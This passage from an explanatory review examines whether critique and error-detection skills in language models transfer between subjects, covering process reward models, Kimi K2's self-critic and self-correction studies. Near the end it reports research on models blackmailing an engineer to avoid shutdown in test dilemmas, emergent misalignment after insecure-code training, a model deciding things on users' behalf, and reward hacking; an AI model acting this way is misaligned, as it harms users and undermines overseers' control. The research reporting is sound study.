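| History | 49.20 | 0.20 | 1.47 |

The philosophy test had 149 questions, so a gain of 0.34 points is about half a question, which is possible if the percentages are averaged over several sets of sampled solutions. Even the 4.80-point gain in mathematics is only about seven questions out of 150, so the figure for any one subject is uncertain. But the nine subjects that Zeng and colleagues class as furthest from mathematics had 1,309 questions in total, and the detector gained 0.40 points on them, or about five questions.

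Physics and chemistry questions often require calculation, so the gains there may be near transfer. The results in business and computer science also suggest this. The detector gained 1.68 points in business, where many questions probably require calculation, but only 0.33 in computer science, even though it is usually considered closer to mathematics.

Other detectors trained on mathematics had similar results. (In the paper's abstract, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM has a gain of 1.3 points in law, but in the full results that figure is for a different detector, Math-Shepherd.) The best of these detectors outside mathematics was one that Zeng and colleagues trained on the same PRM800K data but built from Llama, a general-purpose model. It gained 0.86 points across the nine distant subjects, about twice as much as the detector built from a model specialised in mathematics. The difference is only six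 questions, but it would be expected if detecting errors in law or biology depends on already knowing some law or biology.

### Training on many subjects

To make VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues had a model write solutions to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions that were not in the test. A larger model, given the correct answer, then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers fine-tuned their Llama-based detector on the resulting 84,098 labelled solutions.

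VersaPRM gained 3.31 points across the nine distant subjects. Practice with the format could explain some of this gain, since the training and test questions came from the same collection. To check, the researchers trained one detector only on the mathematics questions and another on a random mixture of the same size. This comparison is equivalent to using an active control group. The detector trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better even in mathematics, so neither the format nor the amount of data explains its advantage.

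However, VersaPRM had trained on law questions, so its gain in law is not far transfer. To find out whether training on varied subjects produces a general skill, a developer would have to leave law out of the training and then test the detector on law questions.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on other subjects did better if it had first trained on mathematics. The earlier training improved its results in mathematics but seems to have added almost nothing in the other subjects.

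A detector built from the mathematics-specialised Qwen model did worse than VersaPRM after the same multi-subject training. The researchers attribute this to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge, and Willingham makes the same argument about people.

### Planning puzzles

In *RetraceQA* (2026), Molfese and colleagues found that leading process reward models struggle outside mathematics, particularly with commonsense reasoning. Pisano and Navigli cite this in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) as further evidence that detectors trained on mathematics transfer poorly, but their own results are more encouraging. When they added planning puzzles to the training data, their detectors' scores rose in biology, medicine and other subjects unrelated to the puzzles.

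In a planning puzzle, the solver has to find a sequence of moves that leads from a starting position to a goal, for example by using a ferry that holds one car to deliver several cars to different ports. Because the rules are exact, a program can work out the best plan and score any move without human help. Pisano and Navigli used five scores:

| Score | Kind of move | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | Loading a second car onto a full ferry |
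| 0.25 | Makes the goal unreachable | Pushing a box into a corner when it belongs elsewhere |
| 0.5 | Will have to be undone | Sailing away empty from a port where a car is waiting |
| 0.75 | Allowed, but not part of a best plan | Delivering a car by way of a port that is not on the route |
| 1 | Part of a best plan | Sailing straight to the car's destination |

They produced about a million scored moves from 11 kinds of puzzle and used templates to turn each move into a sentence. They then trained two pairs of detectors, one built from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model. In each pair, one detector trained on PRM800K alone and the other on both PRM800K and the planning moves.

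The main test outside mathematics was MR-Ben, a collection of worked solutions in subjects including biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. The detector has to identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. ProcessBench sets the same task for mathematics. Both use a score called F1, which combines two percentages:

F1 = 2 × E × C ÷ (E + C)

E is the percentage of faulty solutions in which the detector picks exactly the first wrong step, and C is the percentage of correct solutions that it accepts. A detector that accepts everything has E = 0 and C = 100, which gives an ordinary average of 50 but an F1 of 0. F1 is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector needs both to be reasonably high to score well.

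These are averages for the five subjects other than mathematics. The F1 column averages the subjects' F1 scores, so it does not exactly equal the F1 calculated from the other two columns.

| Detector | First error located (E, %) | Correct solutions accepted (C, %) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics only | 18.9 | 54.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen, mathematics and planning | 26.4 | 48.2 | 33.5 |
| Llama, mathematics only | 15.8 | 75.9 | 25.9 |
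| Llama, mathematics and planning | 25.8 | 59.9 | 35.7 |

Both detectors located more errors after training on planning, but they also raised more false alarms. The share of correct solutions that the Llama detector objected to rose from 24% to 40%. On an equal mixture of faulty and correct solutions, it would be right 43% of the time, down from 46%. Its F1 still rose by almost ten points because E, the smaller of its two components, increased. The Qwen detector would improve slightly on the same mixture, from 36.6% to 37.3%.

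Some of the gain may therefore come from a lower threshold for objecting, since a detector that objects more often will locate more errors, partly by luck. Pisano and Navigli could test this by making the older detectors object just as often and then comparing how many errors each located. If the city official's memo is mostly sound, a detector with more false alarms could be worse to work with even if its F1 is higher.

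The comparison also did not control for the amount of data. Pisano and Navigli doubled the training set to about 700,000 examples by adding planning examples to the mathematical ones. Another 350,000 examples from mathematics, or from any other subject, might have helped as much. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing training sets of equal size.

A Qwen detector trained only on planning puzzles had an F1 of 12.8 outside mathematics, less than half that of the detector trained only on PRM800K. Pisano and Navigli had expected mixed data to work better because the template sentences do not read like natural reasoning. On a held-out puzzle about switching off lights, planning examples raised the mixed-data Qwen detector's F1 from 25.7 to 80.7. This was near transfer, since the new puzzle had the same structure of moves, conditions and goals as the training puzzles.

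The effect on mathematics was small and uneven. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose by just over two points for each detector. Most of the gain came from school-level problems. On the two sets of competition problems, three of the four scores fell.

Pisano and Navigli also read 100 examples to see which kinds of error the detectors caught. Detectors trained on planning were better at spotting badly posed problems, such as those that begin with an invalid assumption. In a medical example, the planning-trained detector gave a low score to a step that confused what RNA is made of with what it does in the cell. The researchers suggest that learning to check whether a move's conditions hold carries over to checking reasoning in ordinary language.

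If they are right, this kind of transfer would help with the memo, because a reviewer should ask whether the police recorded crimes the same way throughout. The medical example also fits Ennis's distinction between ability and disposition. Ferry puzzles contain no facts about RNA, so the model must have learned those facts earlier, and the new training may have made it more likely to use them. But a reading of 100 examples is weak evidence for a habit, especially when the same detectors also became more likely to flag correct work as wrong.

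### Planted errors in logic

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from logic to mathematics. They used a program to build chains of logical deductions and then planted one error in each. For example, a rule might require exactly one of two statements to be true, and the faulty step would treat both as true. The program recalculated every later step from the false result, so the rest of the chain remained consistent with the mistake. It also checked that the planted step did not follow from the earlier ones.

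A language model could then learn from stories based on these chains. In one story about a baker, the symbols became statements about pastries and children's parties. CriticGPT's training also used planted errors, but Chi and Wang could check mechanically that each error was the first in its chain.

A Llama model's average F1 on ProcessBench was 4.1 before training on these examples, 10.0 after training on 5,000 of them and 19.2 after 20,000. The model had not been trained to find errors in mathematical solutions, so the increase suggests that something useful transferred.

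Chi and Wang call the scores low. Pisano and Navigli's Llama detector, trained on mathematics, had an F1 of 46.9 on the same benchmark, though the two teams trained their models differently. The starting point of 4.1 also exaggerates the transfer. The untrained model had not been trained to score steps, and a model that accepts or rejects nearly everything will have an F1 close to zero regardless of its ability. Part of the rise to 19.2 could therefore come from learning how to do the task. A better control would be a detector trained on the same number of examples with labels that carried no information about logic.

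Some of their other results suggest that mathematical training transfers to logic. They had a Qwen model write eight solutions to each of various logic and language problems, and used different models to choose the best one. The average score was 56.7% when the untrained Qwen model chose, 61.0% with a version adapted to mathematics, and 61.5% with the detector trained on planted logic errors. The mathematics version also raised the score on MMLU-Pro questions without mathematics, from 40.9% to 44.5%. This is more transfer than Zeng and colleagues found, although choosing from eight solutions is a different test from improving on a vote.

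### Finding errors and correcting them

A detector that only produces scores leaves the correction to another model. This division would have worked well for the models that Tyen and colleagues tested in 2023, which were better at correcting mistakes than at finding them. The researchers also asked whether a model that learned to find mistakes in one kind of puzzle could find them in another.

They trained a small model on four kinds of puzzle and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each kind had been the one left out. For comparison, they gave a much larger model three examples in its prompt. These are the percentages of solutions for which each model correctly located the first mistake or said there was none:

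| Puzzle left out of training | Small trained model | Larger prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 22 | 12 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 38 | 18 |
| Logical deduction | 6 | 7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 26 | 22 |
| Matching brackets | 34 | 11 |

The small model did better on four of the five puzzles. Tyen and colleagues did not report its accuracy before training, so they could not tell whether the improvement came from transfer or from practice with the format. The model was also too inaccurate to be useful. For most of the puzzles, a detector in simulations had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before corrections fixed more answers than they spoiled.

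Recent general-purpose models have passed that level on some formal tasks. Chi and Wang tested several of them on 100 chains of logic of seven to ten steps. GPT-4o found the first error in 16% of the chains, GPT-5 in 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%. Models are therefore much better at finding mistakes in puzzles than they were in 2023. This improvement does not show how well error-finding transfers between subjects, because the newer models had learned from far more than puzzles.

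Training a critic to improve another model's answers does not necessarily teach it to find errors. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics to comment on mathematical solutions, which a second model then revised. When a critic's reward depended only on the revision, it became either too cautious, which preserved correct answers but left mistakes in place, or too eager, which fixed more mistakes but also spoiled more correct answers.

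The researchers therefore trained the critic in two stages. They first rewarded it for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second stage, they kept this reward and added one for helping the second model reach the right answer. On a set of difficult school mathematics problems, the larger of their two main critics judged 85.2% of the original answers correctly, compared with 71.4% for a critic trained with the method that Xie and colleagues had used for code. The final answers also improved, from 53.9% correct to 58.4%.

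The two tests that Xi and colleagues call "out-of-domain" are, by their own description, also mathematical reasoning. SVAMP consists of word problems, and TheoremQA has questions that require theorems. On SVAMP, the second model's accuracy rose from 80.3% without a critic to 89.7% with one. On TheoremQA, it rose from 19.4% to 21.4%. These gains on new problem sets are useful, but they are near transfer. When a paper claims that a critic works outside its domain, it may mean only that the test questions came from a different collection.

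Critiques can also help a model without further training. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected small models' wrong answers to mathematics questions, had another model criticise them, and put up to five of these criticised mistakes in a larger model's prompt. On the same kind of school mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered 59.2% correctly, compared with 55.3% when its prompt contained correct solutions instead.

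The method works partly because small and large models of the same family make similar kinds of mistake. Wu and colleagues also report that it extends to other domains. A more informative experiment on critique skill would swap the examples, so that a model saw critiques of mathematics when answering science questions and critiques of science when answering mathematics questions. If the swapped critiques helped as much as critiques from the same subject, their advice would have to be fairly general. Even then, the experiment would measure problem solving rather than error detection.

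### Scoring steps or judging the whole answer

Detectors might fail outside mathematics because of how they judge as well as what they were trained on. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models that score every step with models that judge the whole answer. Some of each kind produced only a number, while others first wrote out their reasoning.

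In mathematics, among the models that produced only a number, those that scored each step did better than those that scored the whole answer. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested all four types of model on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The most reliable type wrote out its reasoning and then judged the answer as a whole, while the least successful wrote out its reasoning about each step. Because every type was trained on all the subjects, this did not test transfer from mathematics, but it suggests that a design chosen for its results in mathematics may be wrong for law or medicine.

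Lee and colleagues give two main reasons. First, a long solution gives the detector more chances to reject a correct step. Second, step labels are less reliable outside mathematics, because experts are expensive and researchers usually use a language model instead. Zeng and colleagues estimate, for example, that VersaPRM's labels were right for only about three-quarters of solutions.

The evidence on solution length is mixed. Models that reasoned about each step had a clearly smaller gain over plain voting in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61). For models that only scored steps, the gain was almost unrelated to length (−0.06). However, when the researchers compared short and long solutions directly, both types became less accurate than the whole-answer models.

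Step scorers also have trouble with solutions that go wrong and then recover. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Step scorers usually learn that everything after the first error is wrong, so they tend to reject these solutions. Models that judged the whole answer did better on them. The accuracy of these models fell sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so they were not just recognising correct final answers.

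A memo is more like a solution that recovers from an error than like a proof. It might give four reasons for hiring police officers, and the recommendation could still be sensible if one of them is weak. Using the lowest step score as the memo's score would grade all of it by its weakest sentence. An official would want to know about the weak reason, but would also need to know whether the recommendation depends on it.

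### Answer keys in every subject

Every MMLU-Pro question has an answer key, and ProcessBench and MR-Ben record the first wrong step. The gains and failures in these tests therefore show how well error detectors transfer to new subjects, but provide almost no evidence about transfer to tasks where answers are checked differently. In a supplementary experiment, Xi and colleagues did apply their method to news summaries, which a simple rule cannot mark as right or wrong, but their main results do not include this experiment.

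VersaPRM's training data also depended on the answer key. Zeng and colleagues checked the labelling model's verdicts against their own on solutions to 30 questions, and agreed with 83% of its verdicts on the solutions it had labelled as correct. They then removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from its instructions and had it label the solutions again. Agreement on the same group of solutions fell to 7%, as the model now marked most of the sound ones as flawed. Because they removed both at once, they can't say how much of the drop came from losing the answer. Still, a developer labelling the steps of policy memos this way could supply definitions but would have no correct answer.

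Even the voting method depends on questions with short answers, where many solutions can agree, for example on option C of a law question. Sixteen memos on crime would all be different, so a developer would have to choose the one with the highest score. Zeng and colleagues also tested choosing the highest-scoring solution. Outside mathematics, even in the neighbouring sciences, detectors trained on mathematics did no better this way than a plain vote.

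## Kimi K2: a self-critic for open-ended answers, trained on checkable tasks

The law and history questions in the previous section had answer keys. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a critic for requests without them, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Moonshot trained its K2 model partly on the model's own judgments of its answers. It also kept updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, and claims that this can "enhance the critic's judgment on complex tasks that lack explicit reward signals", which would be far transfer in critique.

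### How the training loop works

K2 acts as both writer and critic. The training has five steps:

1. Moonshot fine-tunes K2 on preference data, which show which answers to a request are better. This gives the critic its initial ability to judge.
2. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to the same open-ended request.
3. K2 then compares these answers in pairs, using written lists of criteria called rubrics, and ranks them.
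4. The ranking determines the rewards, so K2 becomes more likely to write the kinds of answer it ranked highly.
5. K2 also works on tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and programming. Moonshot uses these attempts to keep updating the critic.

The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same request:

relative reward = reward of this answer − average reward of all the answers

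Suppose K2 writes four versions of the memo on crime, and each version's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A critic that overlooks the faulty causal claim might rank them like this:

| Version | Comparisons won | Reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States clearly that hiring officers raises crime | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Makes the same claim less clearly | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
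| Explains that cities may hire officers because crime is high | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Rambles and reaches no conclusion | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

Training would then make K2 more likely to repeat the mistake and less likely to write the version that avoids it. The best of four bad memos would also earn a positive relative reward, because the critic only compares them with one another.

The fifth step is meant to keep the critic's judgments sound. If the critic prefers a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, the answer key reveals the mistake and the update can correct it. The memo has no answer key, so Moonshot is relying on the critic to learn something from the mathematics problem that also applies to policing.

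As K2 improves, its answers look less and less like those the critic first learned to judge, and Moonshot wants the critic's standards to keep pace. The update may simply help with this, which could make the critic more reliable on mathematics and code without making it any better at judging memos.

### What the rubrics reward

Moonshot's three core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery, but none covers whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Moonshot's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of requests, and K2 can weigh most rubrics against its own learned standards for a good answer.

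Two further rules are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving its answers. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good. Without the second rule, K2 might learn to persuade its critic instead of writing better memos.

Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is uncertain. The rubrics discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single, decisive recommendation. This is usually harmless in mathematics, where most problems have one right answer. But someone writing a memo on crime often needs to state how uncertain the figures are, and a critic that marks the memo down for this is applying the wrong standard. More practice on mathematics would not correct this preference for confidence and might strengthen it.

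Moonshot also trained a separate model to find sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the material provided. This model is closer to what the official needs because it looks for a specific fault in ordinary prose. It would catch a figure missing from the memo's sources, but it would probably miss a change in how the police record assaults if none of the sources mentioned it.

### Did the checkable tasks improve the critic?

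In its account of K2's reinforcement learning and evaluations, Moonshot reports no comparison with a version whose critic stopped learning after the first step, and no test of the critic itself on open-ended work. Moonshot says the whole method improved K2's creative writing and its understanding of what users want, but K2 had also received new training data, a new training algorithm and extensive practice with software tools.

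K2 wrote well by the standards of mid-2025. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, it won 85.0% of comparisons, while six rival models won between 54.6% and 72.8%. In a public ranking based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users, it came fifth overall and first among models that anyone can download. These results are compatible with Moonshot's claim, but the preference data and rubrics alone could have produced much the same results.

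The next model's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes reward models that score coding, search and other agents as well as chat. They assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and the appearance of finished documents. Moonshot applies them "on top of verified reward signals", so the reward models cover what a program can't check. This design is more cautious than relying on transfer, because each reward covers the qualities it can measure. Moonshot also uses several alternative rubrics so the model cannot succeed by satisfying just one.

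K2.5 provides some evidence of transfer, though not of critique skill. After reinforcement learning on tasks with images, its scores on three text-only benchmarks rose by about two points each, for example from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro. Moonshot thinks the visual tasks made the model better at extracting structured information. But the scores only compare the model before and after this training, not with a model given the same amount of training on text, and all three benchmarks have answer keys.

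The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but no critic. In its announcement of the model, Kimi (2026) reports that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the user's wishes are unclear, because its training emphasised long, difficult tasks. A habit useful in one kind of work has apparently spread to work where it is unhelpful, much like negative transfer in people.

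### What mathematics training does for open-ended answers

In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of controlled comparison that Moonshot's claim lacks, although they tested how well models answer rather than how well they criticise. Companies usually train models on mathematics with a verifier, which checks the final answer against a key, and on conversation with a reward model. Comparing the two therefore changes both the questions and the reward, whereas Yin and colleagues varied each separately.

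The experiment started with a small Qwen model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Each version then trained on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many fields with known answers, and open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model that was never given the correct answer.

Two of the tests were MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares open-ended answers with those of a reference model. The AlpacaEval scores are win rates adjusted for answer length.

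| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Many fields | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on chat improved mathematics scores about as much as training on mathematics did, and all the trained models scored within about two points of one another. But on open-ended answers, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier scored half as high as the one trained on chat.

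A verifier checks only the final answer, so a clear solution and a rambling one get the same reward if both give the answer 12. This reward doesn't train the model to write clearly. A reward model scores the whole answer, so it can reward clarity. Yin and colleagues suggest that it also rewards correct reasoning to some extent, because people tend to prefer answers that make sense.

The reward model also needs questions that leave room for better and worse answers. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the questions were mathematics problems, but 12.7 when they came from many fields. Chat requests have no correct answers, so a verifier can't score them, and the experiment can't show how much of the chat model's success came from the requests alone.

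Mathematics training still raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, a large gain on a distant task. Some of that gain may be basic competence, such as staying on the question and finishing the answer. The gain soon levelled off. A model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions scored 30.3. Chat training passed that level with about 1,000 requests and was still improving at 5,000.

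The mathematics scores may have been so similar because the model already had most of the ability and almost any training would have brought it out. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded an earlier Qwen model's solutions at random, and its MATH500 score rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. If Yin and colleagues' model behaved the same way as the earlier Qwen model, its gains in mathematics after chat training are weak evidence that such training teaches mathematics.

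The open-ended results depend on the judge. With a newer judge, the chat model's lead over the mathematics model shrank from 31 points to 13, though the order stayed the same. The chat model also wrote longer answers, but on Arena-Hard it still led by 14 points after a statistical correction for length and formatting.

The order of training mattered too. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained model further on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. Moonshot's continual updates could similarly weaken K2's critic if they are not balanced with preference data.

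But these experiments trained only the writer and kept the critic, a reward model, fixed. If critics learn in the same uneven way, training one on mathematics would make it better at noticing wrong answers but improve its judgment of memos only a little. They may not, since Ruan and colleagues' coding model got better at solving puzzles without becoming a reliable judge of its own programs.

### Judging writing

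Studies of judges and reward models come closer to testing the critic itself. In 2025, Shuangshuang Ying and colleagues collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. They matched the texts in each pair for length and factual accuracy, so a judge could not choose correctly just by spotting an error. They compared the judges' choices with people's.

Standard reward models, which produce only a score, agreed with people 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. General models prompted to judge agreed 53.9% of the time, and reward models trained to write out their reasoning before choosing agreed 81.8% of the time.

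The ability to reason at length was evidently not enough to make a model a good judge of writing, since the group that scored 53.9% included reasoning models. The successful judges had also trained on preferences, which gave them practice at reasoning about what makes one answer better than another. This fits Yin and colleagues' results, in which open-ended quality improved most when both the task and the reward were open-ended. Accuracy also varied widely between genres, so a judge that is good at one kind of writing may be poor at another.

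Training directly on writing seems to help, though not always by much. Daniel Fein and colleagues (2025) trained judges on nearly 44,000 pairs of short stories from Reddit, using readers' votes to label the better story in each pair. The trained judges agreed with the votes on new pairs 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general model tested. This is near transfer, and popularity on Reddit is a rough measure of quality. A judge can also pick the better story without being able to explain what is wrong with the other.

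In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on critiques that people had written of short summaries, then showed the models' critiques to other people who were looking for flaws. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws than they did alone. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries had subtler flaws. The researchers also found signs that the models could detect flaws that their critiques left out. So a developer can train a critic of prose without an answer key, but the readers in this experiment could check each criticism against the original text. The official can't check a criticism of the memo that way if the missing fact is not in any of the memo's sources.

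### Shared blind spots and self-preference

A critic can be good at judging others' work but poor at judging its own. If K2 wrongly treats police figures as a record of all crime, it may write a memo based on that error and then approve the memo because of the same error. Checking more carefully would not help, because every step would be consistent with that error.

Using a different model as the critic helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of many language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would have produced 33% agreement. Models learn from much of the same text and probably pick up many of the same misconceptions.

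Models also tend to favour their own writing. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models judge summaries of news articles, and found that those that were better at recognising their own summaries favoured them more. Training models to recognise their own work strengthened the preference. Myside bias leads to a similar double standard in people, but in models the preference could arise without any motive. Koki Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that models gave unusually high scores to text that was predictable to them, whether or not they had written it, and a model's own writing is predictable to it.

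Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's answer is often the best one available. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using questions with known answers, including mathematics and code. Models that answered better also judged better overall. When strong models were wrong, however, they were especially likely to prefer their own wrong answer to a correct one. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this problem. A memo has no answer key to show whether the model's preference is justified.

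In K2's training, every answer in a comparison comes from K2, so a general preference for its own work could not favour one answer over another. But a preference for predictable text could bias the critic towards the most typical of the four memos and against an unusual one that questioned the police figures.

### Correcting oneself without outside feedback

In 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues proposed Self-Refine, in which a model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it, without further training. Across seven tasks, it improved results by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were large for dialogue and other open-ended writing, and almost zero for mathematics. For 94% of the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked fine.

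Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues measured how much self-correction could harm reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after it reviewed its answers twice. Some earlier studies had found improvements because the researchers used the answer key to tell the model when to stop revising. With the same kind of help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on these problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, but it fell slightly without that help.

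Huang and colleagues also questioned one of the gains in writing, on a task where the model had to write a passage using a long list of given words. Self-Refine clearly stated the requirement to include every word only in its request for feedback, not in its first prompt. When they put this requirement in the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the words before any self-correction and 75.1% after it. The earlier gain apparently came from clearer instructions rather than from the model criticising its work. Someone who asks for a memo and then tells the model to check it for unsupported claims may see an improvement for the same reason.

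A 2024 review by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues concluded that prompting alone had not produced convincing self-correction, except on tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. It found that reliable outside feedback and large-scale training did work. Aviral Kumar and colleagues reported an example of such training the same year, using reinforcement learning to reward a Gemini model for successful revision. Before the training, revising its first answers lowered the model's score on difficult mathematics problems by 11.2 percentage points. Afterward, revising raised its score by 4.4 points. The reward came from an answer key, so the result shows that models can learn to correct themselves in a formal domain, but not that the skill transfers to memos.

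*Self-Correction Bench* suggests that part of the difficulty is a missing habit. In it, Ken Tsui planted the same errors in users' messages and in models' own answers. On average, 14 models that had not been trained to reason at length failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference. In Ennis's terms, the models had the ability to correct themselves but lacked the disposition. Tsui suspects that ordinary training examples rarely show people catching their own mistakes, whereas models trained with verifiable rewards learn to do so because it leads to more right answers.

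If that habit transfers, K2's practice on mathematics could make it more willing to reconsider a memo. It would still have to recognise what is wrong with the memo, and repeated self-criticism can make a model more confident in a bad answer. Wenda Xu and colleagues (2024) had models score and revise their own translations, other short texts and mathematical reasoning over several rounds. The models overrated their own work relative to independent measures of quality, and the gap grew as they revised. The texts did become more fluent, which may partly explain why the models scored them higher.

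In a single conversation, the bias leads to only one overrated memo, but in K2's loop it would carry over into training. Xu and colleagues found that accurate outside feedback greatly reduced the bias. Moonshot's answer keys and tests provide this feedback for mathematics and code, but feedback on the memo would have to come from someone who knows how the police record crime.

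## How far human results predict what models do, and how to test it

A developer can copy a model, train one copy on proofs and leave the other alone, whereas psychologists can't see how a child who was taught chess would have done without it. Comparing the copies avoids two of the main problems in the human studies, which are that people choose their own subjects and that enthusiastic teachers raise their expectations. But a model starts with far more knowledge than a schoolchild and may learn something different from its training than a child would, so the human results are an uncertain guide.

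### Why models might transfer more

McPeck and Willingham thought people miss faults in unfamiliar subjects mainly because they know too little about them. Lack of knowledge should limit models less. A large model learns from texts on criminology, medicine and contract law before anyone trains it as a critic, so it may already contain the fact that police forces sometimes change how they record assaults. A student leaving a logic course would have to look that up. The model only has to apply it to the memo, and training on proofs might help by making the model check each claim.

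Fine-tuning may also bring out an ability the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and about 24% of its attempts were correct. Training had mostly made good solutions more frequent. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that training with verifiable rewards changes a model's answers but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

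If critique works the same way, a model may already be able to criticise memos, and training on proofs would only need to make it use that ability more often. However, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 patterns of internal activity, linked to reasoning, that were absent early in training and present by the end. The researchers think training built these from scratch. Even where training only brings out an existing ability, it may do so only for the kind of problem used in training.

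### Why they might transfer as little as people do

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score. If a program plants errors in proofs by changing a plus to a minus, a critic can earn full reward by checking signs, and nothing in the training would push it to learn more. CriticGPT had the same problem when it learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors had rarely inserted. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a case in which models improved at optimisation puzzles by following superficial rules of thumb. It also reports that reasoning learned with verifiable rewards helps much less with general questions than with checkable ones.

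A critic who knows a subject may still apply the wrong standard to it. The model has probably learned from other texts how much uncertainty a policy adviser can accept, but training on proofs gives it no practice in using this knowledge and may teach it to demand certainty everywhere.

### What spreads from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes. The models then behaved badly in reply to ordinary requests unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for coding. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

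The educational version is the most informative comparison. Those models also learned to write insecure code, so that skill alone can't explain the bad behaviour. The others seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hand people dangerous code without a warning. In Ennis's terms, this is closer to a disposition than an ability, and it suggests that dispositions may spread more readily than skills. There was a hint of the same pattern in the chess trial in Bangladesh, where the children's attitude to risk changed more clearly than their mathematics. But Betley and colleagues did not compare the spread of a disposition with the spread of a skill, so their result supports the claim that dispositions spread, but not that they spread more readily than skills.

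Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has tried to make good behaviour spread. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then tried different kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
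| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice data looked least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Training on it still worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and gave the best overall result on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases had generally lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits.

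A critic's training could differ in the same way. One version would mark a step as wrong, and another would explain which principle the step breaks and why that matters. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that training on explanations would transfer further, and so does Gick and Holyoak's finding that students transferred more after describing what two stories had in common. But the explanations have to be good. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the final step of rewriting the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values. Claude also probably already knew blackmail was wrong and had to learn to act on that knowledge, whereas a critic may not know that a survey is biased.

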